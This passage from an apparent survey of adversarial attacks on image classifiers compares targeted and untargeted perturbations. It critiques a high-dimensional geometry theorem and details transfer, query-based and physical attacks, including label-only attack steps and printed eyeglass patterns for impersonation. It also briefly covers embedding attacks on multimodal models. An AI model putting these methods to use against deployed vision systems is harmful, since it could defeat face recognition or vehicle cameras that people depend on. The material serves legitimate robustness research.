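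The attack was projected gradient descent with a budget too large to constrain it. It stopped as soon as the answer changed, which gave an estimate of the smallest sufficient change for each image. The change was measured by its mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 norm divided by n. The table gives the MSE within which targeted attacks succeeded on 90 per cent of images, divided by the same figure for untargeted attacks. It covers only the most robust of the sixteen models at each size.

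| Images | Target class | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

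These ratios compare squared distances, so the gap looks larger than it would in most other papers. In L2 norm, reaching an average target required 1.5 to 2 times the change of an untargeted attack, and reaching the hardest target required 1.7 to 2.5 times. Carlini and Wagner's older L2 figures imply a factor of 1.3 to 3 for a random target.

The changes were small. On VegSeed at 400 pixels, an untargeted attack typically changed a colour value by about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 2.5 for an average target and 3 for the hardest. All these figures are for an attacker who can calculate the model's gradients. The gap is wider for an attacker who has to use a surrogate model and hope the result carries over to the real one.

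It is less clear whether the gap shrinks as images grow. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the ratio falls in most cases and attribute the exceptions, mainly ResynthDB at the largest size, to numerical fluctuations in very small numbers. Another possible reason is that the most robust model changes with image size. On ResynthDB it was a MobileNet at the two smaller sizes, an EfficientNet at 256 pixels, and at 400 pixels a classifier built on CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, with JPEG compression. The ratio's jump from 2.52 to 3.90 coincides with the switch to the CLIP-based classifier.

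Food-30 is the cleanest test because the same model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four image sizes. The average ratio falls steadily from 3.56 to 2.63 as size increases, but the ratio for the hardest target rises again at the largest size. The same model was the most robust on VegSeed from 128 pixels upwards, where the average ratio falls from 3.32 to 2.17 and then stays about level. These results show a decline, but they are only seven measurements of one kind of network.

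The group also stress that the difference between the two distortions, as opposed to their ratio, shrinks in every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the untargeted distortion itself fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB, so the difference would have shrunk even at a constant ratio. On ResynthDB the average difference fell by a factor of 18 even though the ratio rose slightly.

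The ratios may also be somewhat too high because the group tuned the step size of the untargeted attack to keep the change small, but used one fixed step size for all targeted attacks. A better-tuned targeted attack might have needed a smaller change.

### Easy and hard targets

Some target classes are much harder to reach than others. In the study's data, the class that was hardest over all images together required 1.4 to 1.9 times the MSE of the average target. Carlini and Wagner instead recorded the hardest class for each image, which would give larger numbers.

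Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tried every pair of source and target class and found that all were attainable in practice. This isn't surprising by itself, since their attack had no effective budget. The small distortions for the hardest targets are better evidence.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined which classes lie near an image. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, they searched for the smallest change that gave any wrong answer. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so small changes in a great many directions can move an image out of its class.

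They also recorded which wrong class each direction led to and calculated the entropy of the results, which is higher when the errors are spread more evenly over the classes. With ordinary training, cars had the lowest entropy, 1.01, which is what two or three equally common wrong classes would give, depending on the base of the logarithm. Trucks had the highest, 1.79, equivalent to between three and six classes. Adversarial training increased the entropy for all ten classes except birds and ships.

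If the nearby errors are more evenly spread, an attacker may find it easier to cause a particular one. That could make the gap smaller on adversarially trained models. Nearly all the ratios in the table come from such models, so they may not carry over to ordinary networks. But the entropy doesn't measure the distance to each class. A class that never appears may be just behind one that appears often, as class 3 is behind class 2 in the example.

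### Concentration of measure

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also present a theorem that the extra difficulty of forcing a chosen class rather than any wrong one vanishes as n grows. The theorem relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills half the space.

Images with n values between 0 and 1 fill an n-dimensional cube. A plane can divide this cube into a darker half, where an image's average value is below 0.5, and a brighter half. An image's L2 distance from the plane is √n times the difference between its average value and 0.5. If the image is pure noise, with every value random, high and low values largely cancel, so the average typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.29/√n. Multiplying by √n gives a typical distance of about 0.29, however large n is. With 480,000 values, two random images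 are typically about 283 apart, yet 95 per cent of random images lie within 0.6 of the plane.

Other ways of cutting the cube in half don't change this much, because of an isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains this type of result by its oldest case, which is that among flat shapes of a given area, a disc grows least when one adds a thin border. For the cube, if A is any set with a volume of at least 1/2, the share of the cube further than ε from A is at most exp(−πε²). This is about 4 per cent for ε = 1 and less than four in a million for ε = 2.

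Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to untargeted attacks. If the region of class i fills at most half of the cube, the regions of all the other classes together fill at least half, so nearly every point of the cube is close to a wrong answer, whatever the classifier. Extending this result to images of class i requires a limit on how densely those images cluster. If U is the highest density of class i compared with an even spread over the cube, the share of its images further than ε from a wrong answer is at most U times the share of points in the cube that are further than ε from one.

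### The proof for a chosen class

This argument doesn't work directly for a chosen class j, because j's region may be far smaller than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues solve this by expanding the region in two stages. They assume that U is finite and that every region has a volume of at least V₀, which doesn't depend on n.

1. Choose a distance ε₀ for which exp(−πε₀²) equals V₀. This gives ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π), and the proof needs a distance just above this.
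2. Expand the region of j by ε₀. The result fills at least half of the cube. If it didn't, the points outside it would fill more than half, and the whole region of j would be further than ε₀ from them. By the concentration bound, the region's volume would then be below V₀, which contradicts the assumption.
3. Expand the result by a further distance ε. Since it already fills half the cube, at most exp(−πε²) of the cube is still outside.
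4. Multiply by U. At most a share U·exp(−πε²) of the images of class i is further than ε + ε₀ from class j.

For an untargeted attack, a distance of ε gives the same guarantee. Choosing the class therefore adds ε₀ to the sufficient distance, and ε₀ is the same for every n. With ten regions of equal volume, V₀ is 0.1 and ε₀ is about 0.86.

Now let γ be the MSE that belongs to ε, so that ε = √(nγ). The sufficient MSE for the chosen class, divided by γ, is

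(1 + ε₀/ε)² = (1 + √(ln(1/V₀)/(πnγ)))².

As n grows with γ fixed, the fraction under the root goes to zero and the ratio goes to 1. The group's final bound has a factor of 2 in front of the root, which makes it looser but doesn't change the limit.

How close real images come to this limit depends on γ. With ten equal regions and 480,000 input values, the ratio is about 1.3 for an MSE of 10⁻⁴, 1.9 for 10⁻⁵ and 5 for 10⁻⁶. The group's untargeted measurements at that size range from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the most robust models, so even if every assumption held, the extra difficulty of forcing a chosen class still wouldn't be negligible. The number of classes matters less because it enters only through a logarithm. With a thousand equal regions, the ratio at 10⁻⁴ rises from 1.3 to about 1.5.

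### Sufficient changes and necessary changes

The proof compares two distances that are sufficient for an attack to succeed, but the distances an attacker actually needs may be much shorter. It therefore doesn't quite establish Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' conclusion that targeted attacks involve only a vanishing relative overhead.

Suppose a classifier sorts random images by average brightness into dark, medium and bright, with a third of the cube in each class. A dark image in the middle of its range has to move about 0.15 to become medium and about 0.40 to become bright. Forcing the class "bright" therefore takes 2.6 times the distance of forcing any wrong class, or 6.8 times the MSE. These distances don't depend on n, for the same reason as before.

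The theorem's assumptions hold here, with V₀ = 1/3 and U = 3, so for any fixed γ, such as 10⁻⁴, both attacks succeed on almost every image once n is large enough. The allowed distance grows with √n and eventually far exceeds the change either attack needs, while the ratio between the two changes stays the same. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed distortion per pixel is eventually enough for either goal, but not that the gap in the table has to close.

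### Why the assumptions fail for real images

The proof assumes that the images of a class spread over the cube without clustering too densely. The group tested this on their own data by estimating the volume of a class. They fitted the smallest box around its images, along the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote the volume as exp(−λn). If λ stays at or above some positive number, the volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. The density U is at least 1/volume, so it grows exponentially.

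The average λ was between 0.80 and 1.28 for 32×32 images, depending on the collection, and between 2.27 and 2.91 for 96×96 images. The bound on the share of safe images, U·exp(−πnγ), is then at least exp(n(λ − πγ)), so it drops below 1 only if γ is greater than λ/π. Even for the lowest of these averages, this requires an MSE of about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey. The theorem therefore gives no information at the distortions that real attacks need, and the group says the same about the untargeted version.

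Their estimate of λ is rough. To get enough images, they made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals, and they don't claim that the copies represent the true distribution. But the estimate would have to be several hundred times too high to change the conclusion.

The attack results support the same conclusion. On VegSeed at 400 pixels, one image in ten needed an L2 change of more than about 4.6. If the attack came anywhere near the smallest change that works, U must be at least 10²⁷ for some class, because otherwise a smaller change would have produced a wrong answer for nearly every image.

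The other assumption, a fixed minimum volume V₀ for every region, is also doubtful. The group argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a considerable part of the cube. This would follow if real images filled the cube, but the group's own measurements show that each class takes up a vanishing part of it. A classifier can get every real image right and still assign almost all of the remaining space, which is mostly noise, to a single class. If the smallest region shrinks like exp(−an) for some a > 0, the ratio becomes (1 + √(a/(πγ)))², which doesn't depend on n, so a chosen class remains harder to force than any wrong class however large n gets.

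With fifteen equal regions and the untargeted distortions for VegSeed, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.8 at 64 pixels and 1.4 at 400. The measured averages are 3.82 and 2.25. Both the calculated and measured ratios fall from 64 to 400 pixels, but the measurements are well above the formula's values, which are supposed to be an upper limit for every target.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, citing Pal and colleagues, note that a classifier can resist small changes only if at least one class is clustered in a tiny volume. Such a classifier is certain to exist if the classes are also far enough apart, but that separation is hard to check for real images. So the theory doesn't settle whether adversarial examples of either kind are avoidable.

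### Is the number of dimensions the cause?

In the measurements, fooling a trained network takes a smaller MSE at higher resolutions, with few exceptions, whether the attack forces a chosen class or any wrong class. This doesn't show that the number of dimensions is responsible, and earlier work by Shafahi and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels and proved that this doesn't change the best robustness any classifier can achieve, once the perturbation budget is scaled to match. Ordinarily trained networks still became much easier to fool on the larger digits. They attributed this to the training, because adversarially trained networks behaved as the proof predicts.

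They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. Both collections have ten classes, but the photographs were far easier to attack. They concluded that image complexity matters more than the number of dimensions.

Their construction can also be applied to the 2026 data. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the smaller image to the most robust 64-pixel model. Averaging never increases the MSE of a change, so an attacker would need at least as large an MSE as against the 64-pixel model alone. On VegSeed that is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ for an untargeted attack, nine times what the best 256-pixel model withstood. The attacker could also take any change that works on the smaller image and copy it into every pixel of the corresponding block, at the same MSE. The targeted and untargeted distances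 would therefore stay roughly the same as at 64 pixels, as would the ratio between them, 3.82.

This is only approximate, because the group shrank their images by interpolation and not by averaging blocks. But it suggests that the size of a classifier's input forces neither the smaller distortions nor the narrower gap. Part of the cause may lie in the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for instance, is about image networks with random weights, and lists earlier proofs that adversarial examples exist for trained networks with two layers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are mainly responsible. A classifier that shrinks its input first would probably also be less accurate, since they found that models for smaller images usually made more mistakes on unaltered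 images.

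## Attacks by someone who cannot see inside the model

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's parameters to calculate gradients. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hopes that they also fool the real one, called the victim model. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model and learns from its outputs, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with test messages.

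Either route can be used to force a chosen class or any wrong class. With full access to the model, forcing a chosen class usually only requires a larger change to the input than causing any wrong class does, but a transfer attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change often fails to force the chosen class.

### Why errors transfer more easily than labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that images altered to cause any error in one network often fooled other networks too. When the images were altered to force a chosen class, the other networks rarely gave that label.

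The three-class example from earlier shows how this can happen. The surrogate gives a dog the logits 2 − 2δ₁ for "dog", 1 + δ₁ − δ₂ for "cat" and −1 + δ₁ + 2δ₂ for "horse". Suppose the victim model has the same logit for "dog" but reverses the sign of δ₂ in the other two, with 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ for "cat" and −1 + δ₁ − 2δ₂ for "horse". The two models give the same logits on the unaltered input.

| Change made on the surrogate | Surrogate's logits (dog, cat, horse) | Victim's logits (dog, cat, horse) |
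|---|---|---|
| Towards "horse": (0.8, 0.8) | 0.4, 1, 1.4 | 0.4, 2.6, −1.8 |
| Towards any error: (0.8, −0.8) | 0.4, 2.6, −1.8 | 0.4, 1, 1.4 |

Both changes make both models wrong, but the two models choose different wrong classes each time. The attacker who wanted "horse" fails on the victim, which outputs "cat", while the attacker who wanted any error succeeds on both models.

Real networks seem to behave somewhat like this. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used heat maps of the image regions that matter most for a given label. The regions for a target class vary widely between networks, although earlier work had found that those for an image's correct class tend to overlap. In one example, the attacker used the network VGG-16 to make a picture look like a marmoset, and the change was concentrated in the lower part of a flower crown. In another network, ResNet-50, the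 regions that mattered most for the marmoset label were further to the lower right, and the attack failed.

The group calculated, for 200 images, how much of the victim's important region the surrogate's region covered. It averaged about 38 per cent for two victim models and 25 per cent for a third. They then changed the attack to spread the target across the whole image. The new attack cuts the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, places each on a blank background, and attacks these nine pictures together with the whole image. Coverage rose to between 50 and 65 per cent, and targeted attacks transferred more often. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an attack that has to work on ten versions of an image is also less likely to depend on peculiarities of the surrogate.

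### The logit loss and longer attacks

Zhao, Liu and Larson proposed another explanation in 2021. Targeted attacks usually minimised cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. An attacker with full access could stop there, but a transfer attacker needs a wide margin because the victim's decision regions differ from those of the model used to craft the attack.

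The size of the gradient can matter even when an attack uses only the sign. Transfer attacks usually add each new gradient to a running sum of the earlier ones, a technique called momentum, and take the sign of the sum. If the new gradients are tiny, they can hardly change the sum, so the attack keeps moving in an outdated direction. Some versions avoid this particular problem by rescaling each gradient before adding it.

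Zhao's group replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, −z_t(x′), which is the target's logit with its sign reversed. The gradient of this loss with respect to the target's logit always has size 1, however probable the target has become. The group also found that targeted attacks need many more iterations than untargeted ones before they stop improving. Earlier tests that stopped after a few iterations may therefore have made targeted transfer look harder than it was.

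Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared cross-entropy with the logit loss on 12 pairs of surrogate and victim, using random targets, 200 iterations and an L∞ budget of 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The logit loss did better on every pair. On average, the victim gave the target label for 9.8 per cent of images with cross-entropy and 21.7 per cent with the logit loss. The choice of surrogate made an even larger difference. With the logit loss, 70 per cent of the images made on ResNet-50 worked on DenseNet-121, compared with 4.1 per cent of those made on Inception v3.

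The choice of loss is only part of the explanation. The group also tried shortening the attack to 160 iterations and then fine-tuning for 10. In those 10 iterations, the attack strengthens features inside the surrogate that point to the target class and weakens those that point to the original class. It then combines the images from successive steps into a weighted average. With fine-tuning, cross-entropy reached an average of 24.6 per cent, slightly more than the logit loss without it, and the logit loss reached 30.4 per cent. Fine-tuning can therefore correct much of the weakness of cross-entropy even when the main attack still uses it.

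A slightly more robust surrogate can also help, depending on the victim model. When the surrogate was a ResNet-50 that had been through very mild adversarial training, the logit attack's success rose from 9.1 to 26.1 per cent on Inception v3 but fell from 61.9 to 55.9 per cent on VGG-16.

### The 2026 transfer benchmark

Results on transfer attacks are often hard to compare because papers use different models, budgets and baselines. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks and tests many of them under common conditions. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-like images, each with a correct label and a target label, and an L∞ budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks ran for 10 iterations and targeted attacks for 300. The surrogate was ResNet-50 unless an attack required something else.

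The target models included seven other ordinary networks. Three were convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image, and four were vision transformers or related designs, which divide the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Five more models had defenses. One used adversarial training, another classified many noisy copies of each image, and the other three tried to remove the perturbation.

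An attack's success rate on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its success rate on other models. The basic untargeted iterative attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6 per cent of images, but the same images fooled VGG-16 only 36.5 per cent of the time and the vision transformer ViT only 7.5 per cent. The one-step FGSM attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2 per cent of images but did better than the iterative attack on the other two models, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6 per cent and ViT on 11.9 per cent. Wang's group say the iterative attack overfits, exploiting details of the surrogate that other models don't share.

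Newer attacks are designed to avoid this. L2T learns which combinations of image transformations to apply before each gradient calculation. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, DeCoWA warps it, and STM mixes it with copies in other artistic styles. BFA instead attacks the features inside the surrogate that seem most likely to matter to other models. Wang's group tested these five methods for both goals. The table shows their average results in per cent, excluding the surrogate, separately for the seven ordinary victims and the five defended ones.

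| Attack | Any wrong class, ordinary victims | Any wrong class, defended victims | Chosen class, ordinary victims | Chosen class, defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 85.5 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 18.5 |
| BSR | 84.5 | 54.3 | 27.0 | 3.6 |
| DeCoWA | 81.8 | 60.5 | 25.9 | 5.6 |
| BFA | 80.7 | 52.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| STM | 79.3 | 59.3 | 15.1 | 4.6 |

On ordinary victim models, the five attacks' success rates are within about 6 percentage points of each other when any wrong class counts. For a chosen class, they range from 4 to 78 per cent, even though the targeted attacks ran for 30 times as many iterations. So an attack's untargeted success rate is a poor guide to how well it will transfer a chosen label. BFA reached the target on only 24.8 per cent of images even on ResNet-50 itself, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain its failure.

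Wang and colleagues give only one formula for success in their benchmark, and it counts every wrong answer, which would be the wrong measure for targeted attacks. Their targeted results must count only answers that match the target class, because nearly all the targeted attacks score close to zero against the adversarially trained model, while even the weakest untargeted attacks score about 40 per cent against it. If any wrong answer had counted, the targeted scores would surely have been much higher. One attack, OPS, is an exception, with 45.2 per cent in the targeted results, so its figures may not be comparable with the others.

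Most of that 40 per cent is probably ordinary mistakes, since the figure hardly changes from one weak attack to the next. An untargeted success rate includes the errors a model would have made anyway, while a targeted rate includes hardly any of them, because with 1,000 classes an ordinary mistake seldom matches the target. The gap between the two rates on defended models is therefore larger than the attacks alone would produce.

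Still, four of the five defended models resisted targeted attacks well. L2T reached its target on less than 3 per cent of images against each of these four, but on 86.8 per cent against HGD, a defence that removes noise.

Wang's group conclude that attacks designed for the targeted goal generally do better than untargeted attacks adapted to it. Their results for attacks that transform the image don't support this. The four designed for the targeted goal average 21 per cent over all the models, including the surrogate, while four adapted ones (L2T, BSR, DeCoWA and STM) average 30 per cent. Wang's group name the Everywhere attack of Zeng's group as the best of these, at 41.3 per cent, but L2T scored 56.6 per cent. The conclusion holds better for attacks that change the loss function, where all five specialised attacks did better than BFA and another adapted method.

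Attacking several surrogates together, an approach that goes back to Liu's group, doesn't necessarily help an attacker force a chosen class on another model. The simplest version, which combines four convolutional networks, caused some error on 32 to 68 per cent of images across four transformer models, but it produced the chosen class on no more than 1 per cent. A more elaborate version, which samples many variants of a surrogate, raised that to between 15 and 69 per cent.

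Even results for the same attack can differ greatly between studies. Zeng's group report that images crafted on ResNet-50 with the logit attack made VGG-16 predict the target class 61.9 per cent of the time, whereas Wang's group found 22.8 per cent with the same budget and more iterations. The two groups combined the loss with different techniques. They may also have used different ResNet-50 weights, since Wang's group recommend newer ones that are harder to attack. In their test, the logit attack succeeded on only 57.2 per cent of images even against ResNet-50 itself.

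Attacks also succeed less often with a smaller perturbation budget. In the 2024 tests by Zeng's group, the logit attack with fine-tuning had an average success rate of 59.1 per cent over ten targets and three victim models at a budget of 16/255. Halving the budget to 8/255 reduced the average to 30.6 per cent, and the rate on Inception v3 from 23.2 to 2.7 per cent.

### Why some target classes transfer better

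Success rates differ widely between target classes, which an average over random targets does not show. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zeng's group found that the logit attack transferred on 38.6 per cent of images with random targets, but on 25.8 per cent when the target was always the class rated least likely before the attack.

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to force chosen classes using a surrogate that had not been trained for the victim's task. The surrogate was CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gives an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The attacker therefore needs to know only the names of the victim's classes and can use public images of other things.

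The attack looks for one perturbation to add to every image. At each step, it adds the current perturbation to a batch of public images, rotates, shifts and partly covers them at random, and compares the altered images' embeddings with those of the originals. Suppose a picture shows a lamp and the target is "bicycle". The attack adjusts the perturbation so that the picture's embedding moves in the direction from the embedding of the word "lamp" to that of "bicycle", and less in the directions of the other class names. Comparing directions cancels out some peculiarities of the public images, such as a blue tint, because they affect the embeddings of both the original and altered images.

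The default budget was 32/255, twice that of the 2026 benchmark. The table shows the percentage of cases in which victim models gave the target label. These models were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first column averages five families of convolutional network, and the last averages all seven families.

| Target | Convolutional networks | ViT | Swin | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
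| Bicycle | 92.3 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Tiger | 86.6 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 89.1 |
| Motorcycle | 84.5 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 86.5 |
| Cup | 71.3 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 78.7 |
| Road | 20.7 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 40.5 |

The average of 40.5 per cent for "road" describes none of these victim models well, because the attack worked on the two transformer families, ViT and Swin, and mostly failed on the convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues explain the low average by saying that some classes depend on features, such as colours or broad, smooth patterns, that small perturbations can't easily imitate. This is plausible for a road, which has fewer distinctive details than a bicycle, but it doesn't explain why the transformers were so easy to fool.

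One possible reason is that the version of CLIP used as the surrogate is a vision transformer, so it may share more features with ViT and Swin. Another is that the group adapted pre-trained ViT and Swin models to CIFAR-100, while the convolutional networks came from a different collection. The transformers were also more accurate on unaltered images, at over 90 per cent compared with 70 to 77 per cent for the convolutional networks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

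On ImageNet, the hardest of five targets was "Labrador retriever", with an average success rate of 23.0 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for "hen". Here the transformers were no easier to fool than the other networks. "Labrador retriever" may be a hard target because similar classes compete with it. It was among the victim's five highest-scoring classes for 63.4 per cent of the altered images, so the perturbation often made an image resemble a Labrador without making that the top answer. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and an attack that makes an image look like a dog doesn't determine which breed scores highest. Xu's group make a similar point about "hen", which competes with "rooster" and "partridge".

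The general surrogate wasn't much more effective than the best alternative. The CGNC attack, which used a surrogate trained on ImageNet, averaged 66.9 per cent for "hen" in the same comparison. When Xu's group used CLIP as the surrogate for three earlier attacks, the best of them reached only 28.2 per cent. The main advance is therefore that the attacker no longer needs a model trained on the victim's classes. At a budget of 16/255, the new attack's average fell to 30.4 per cent.

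### Query attacks that use scores

Wang's group classifies query attacks by which of the victim model's outputs the attacker can see. Score-based attacks use the logits or probabilities, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label.

With scores, an attacker can estimate a gradient without knowing any parameters. If J is the objective, such as the target's margin, the attacker raises one pixel by a small amount h, lowers it by h in a second query, and calculates

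(J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 for pixel i and 0 everywhere else. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a complete gradient would take 301,056 queries. Practical attacks change many pixels at once in random directions and accept a rougher estimate.

Only the objective J differs between the two goals; the procedure is the same. An untargeted attacker needs the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, which a service is likely to return. A targeted attacker needs the target class's score. If the service returns only its five most likely classes, the attacker can't see that score until the target is among them, and so may have nothing to measure at the start.

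### Query attacks that use only the label

The attacker learns even less when the model returns only a label. Almost every small change to a dog photograph leaves the answer at "dog", so the attacker can't tell whether a change helped. Decision-based attacks commonly solve this by starting from an input that already gets the desired wrong answer and moving it towards the original photograph without losing that answer.

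For an untargeted attack, finding a starting point is easy. The attacker can add more and more random noise to the dog until the label changes. This seldom works for a targeted attack, because the noise leads to whichever class happens to be there, and that is rarely the chosen one. If the target is "horse", the attacker starts with a photograph of a horse. The attack then usually proceeds as follows:

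1. Blend the horse h with the dog x as (1 − λ)x + λh, and search for the smallest λ at which the victim still answers "horse". Halving the interval with each query locates a boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance after ten queries.
2. Make small random changes to the blended image and note which ones keep the answer "horse". Together they indicate which way the boundary faces.
3. Use this to find a nearby point that is closer to the dog and still gets the answer "horse".
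4. Repeat until the difference from the dog is within the budget or the queries run out.

After the first step, the image is usually still an obvious mixture of two animals, and the attacker uses most of the queries to make the horse disappear. An untargeted attacker may move the image through any wrong class, but a targeted attacker has to keep it classified as "horse", even where the "cat" region lies between the current image and the dog image.

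Xu's group cite 10,000 to 50,000 queries for targeted decision-based attacks, which force a chosen class. Elsewhere they give a lower end of 5,000, which seems to come from a more recent method that succeeded on only 36 to 48 per cent of ImageNet images with that many queries. An untargeted attack should need no more queries than a targeted one, because the attacker could run the targeted attack and stop as soon as any wrong answer comes within the budget.

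An attacker can also combine transfer with queries. Xu's group used their CLIP-based perturbation as the starting point for the Sign Flip Attack, a decision-based method that randomly reverses the direction of the change at a few pixels and checks the resulting label. Against ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, this reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the attacks succeeded within 12 queries because the transferred perturbation was already nearly sufficient. Given the overall average, the other half must still have needed well over 4,000 queries on average, so transfer helped them only modestly.

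### When the target is a description

Multimodal models take images and text together, and many answer in free text. A model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so f(x′) = t no longer defines a targeted attack. The attacker may want a description such as "a young chicken behind a fence", which the model could phrase in many ways.

One approach defines the target as an embedding. Xu's group describe an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that alters an image so that its embedding matches that of any input the attacker chooses, including text or another kind of input. The attacker can then affect every system that uses the same embedding model or a similar one. Dong and colleagues' untargeted attack disturbs the image's embedding so that the model misidentifies the main object. Neither attack needs a list of classes, but changing the embedding as planned doesn't guarantee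 that the final answer will mention the target.

Xu's group therefore judged the answers themselves. They added a perturbation targeting "hen" to 100 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255, and asked each model to classify the image briefly. They sorted the answers into five kinds. The last column shows whether the same answers would meet the ordinary untargeted goal for a photograph of a monkey.

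| The model's answer | The group's name for it | Success for the target "hen"? | Success if any error will do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | Deception | Yes | Yes |
| A monkey and a hen | Ambiguity | Yes | Unclear |
| Something else, such as a cat | Misleading | No | Yes |
| A monkey, with a hen as an unnatural layer | Detection | No | No |
| Only a monkey | Resilience | No | No |

An attacker might want a model to describe a picture of a monkey as a hen, and the model might answer "a monkey and a hen". If this counts as a targeted success, a targeted success is not always an untargeted one, because the answer still includes the correct object. A stricter test would count only answers that name the hen and not the monkey. The better test depends on how the answer is used. A filter that searches the answer for "monkey" would still find it, but one that searches for "hen" would raise a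 false alarm.

The group used a similar pair of criteria for image search, which returns a set of pictures or labels. The narrow criterion accepts only the target itself, including its subspecies and synonyms. The broad one also accepts objects that look like the target, such as a plate with a hen pattern, and related classes, such as other birds. The broad criterion is therefore closer to targeting a set T of acceptable classes than a single class. It is also ambiguous if the original photograph already shows a bird, because a correct answer could then count as a related class.

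## Evasion outside the laboratory

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker creates an image file and submits it directly. An attacker who walks past a camera or puts a sticker on a road sign controls only part of what the camera records, and one who sends malware must make sure the program still runs. Researchers working under these limits have forced both chosen and arbitrary errors, mostly in models they had trained or could inspect. The real offenders whose methods are known used simpler techniques.

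### Changes that have to survive a camera

A car's camera sees a road sign from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list further obstacles: the attacker can't control the background, the camera may not register a very small change, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly.

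Printing error alone can be much larger than the changes made in a digital attack. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network with digital changes that averaged 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning such changes introduced an average error of 22.9.

Researchers at first disagreed about whether physical attacks could work at all. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated one in 2016, that Lu and colleagues soon argued that such attacks rarely survive realistic changes of view, and that Athalye and colleagues then produced more robust ones. The method associated with Athalye's group is expectation over transformation. It optimises a single change for many views together. Let T be a random transformation of the image, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness, and let E be the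 average over these transformations. The attacker then chooses x′ as follows:

- Untargeted: maximise E[L(θ, T(x′), y)].
- Targeted: minimise E[L(θ, T(x′), t)].

Suppose an attacker can colour either patch A or patch B on a sign. Colouring A gives the target class a margin of 2 from the front but −2 from the side, while colouring B gives it a margin of 1 from both. An attacker who considers only the front view picks A, which fails from the side. The average margin is 0 for A and 1 for B, so an attacker who averages over the views picks B.

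A high average margin doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds from every view. Margins of 5 and −1 have a higher average than 1 and 1, but the attack fails from the second view. A targeted attack is also harder here, because every view has to produce the same wrong class, while an untargeted attack can cause a different error from each one.

The result depends on which transformations the attacker includes. Eykholt and colleagues argue that computer-generated transformations may miss physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs under varying conditions. Sharif and colleagues similarly optimised each change over a set of photographs of the person who would wear it.

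### Eyeglass frames: dodging and impersonation

Both goals occur in face recognition. An attacker trying to unlock another person's phone has to be recognized as that person, which Sharif and colleagues call impersonation. To avoid surveillance, an attacker only has to be mistaken for anyone else, which they call dodging.

"Accessorize to a Crime" tested both goals with coloured patterns printed on eyeglass frames. Three of its authors wore the frames, and the attacker knew the parameters of the two networks under attack. One network recognised 10 people and the other 143, including the three wearers. Without the frames, both networks identified all three correctly in every image. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence was also above 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger.

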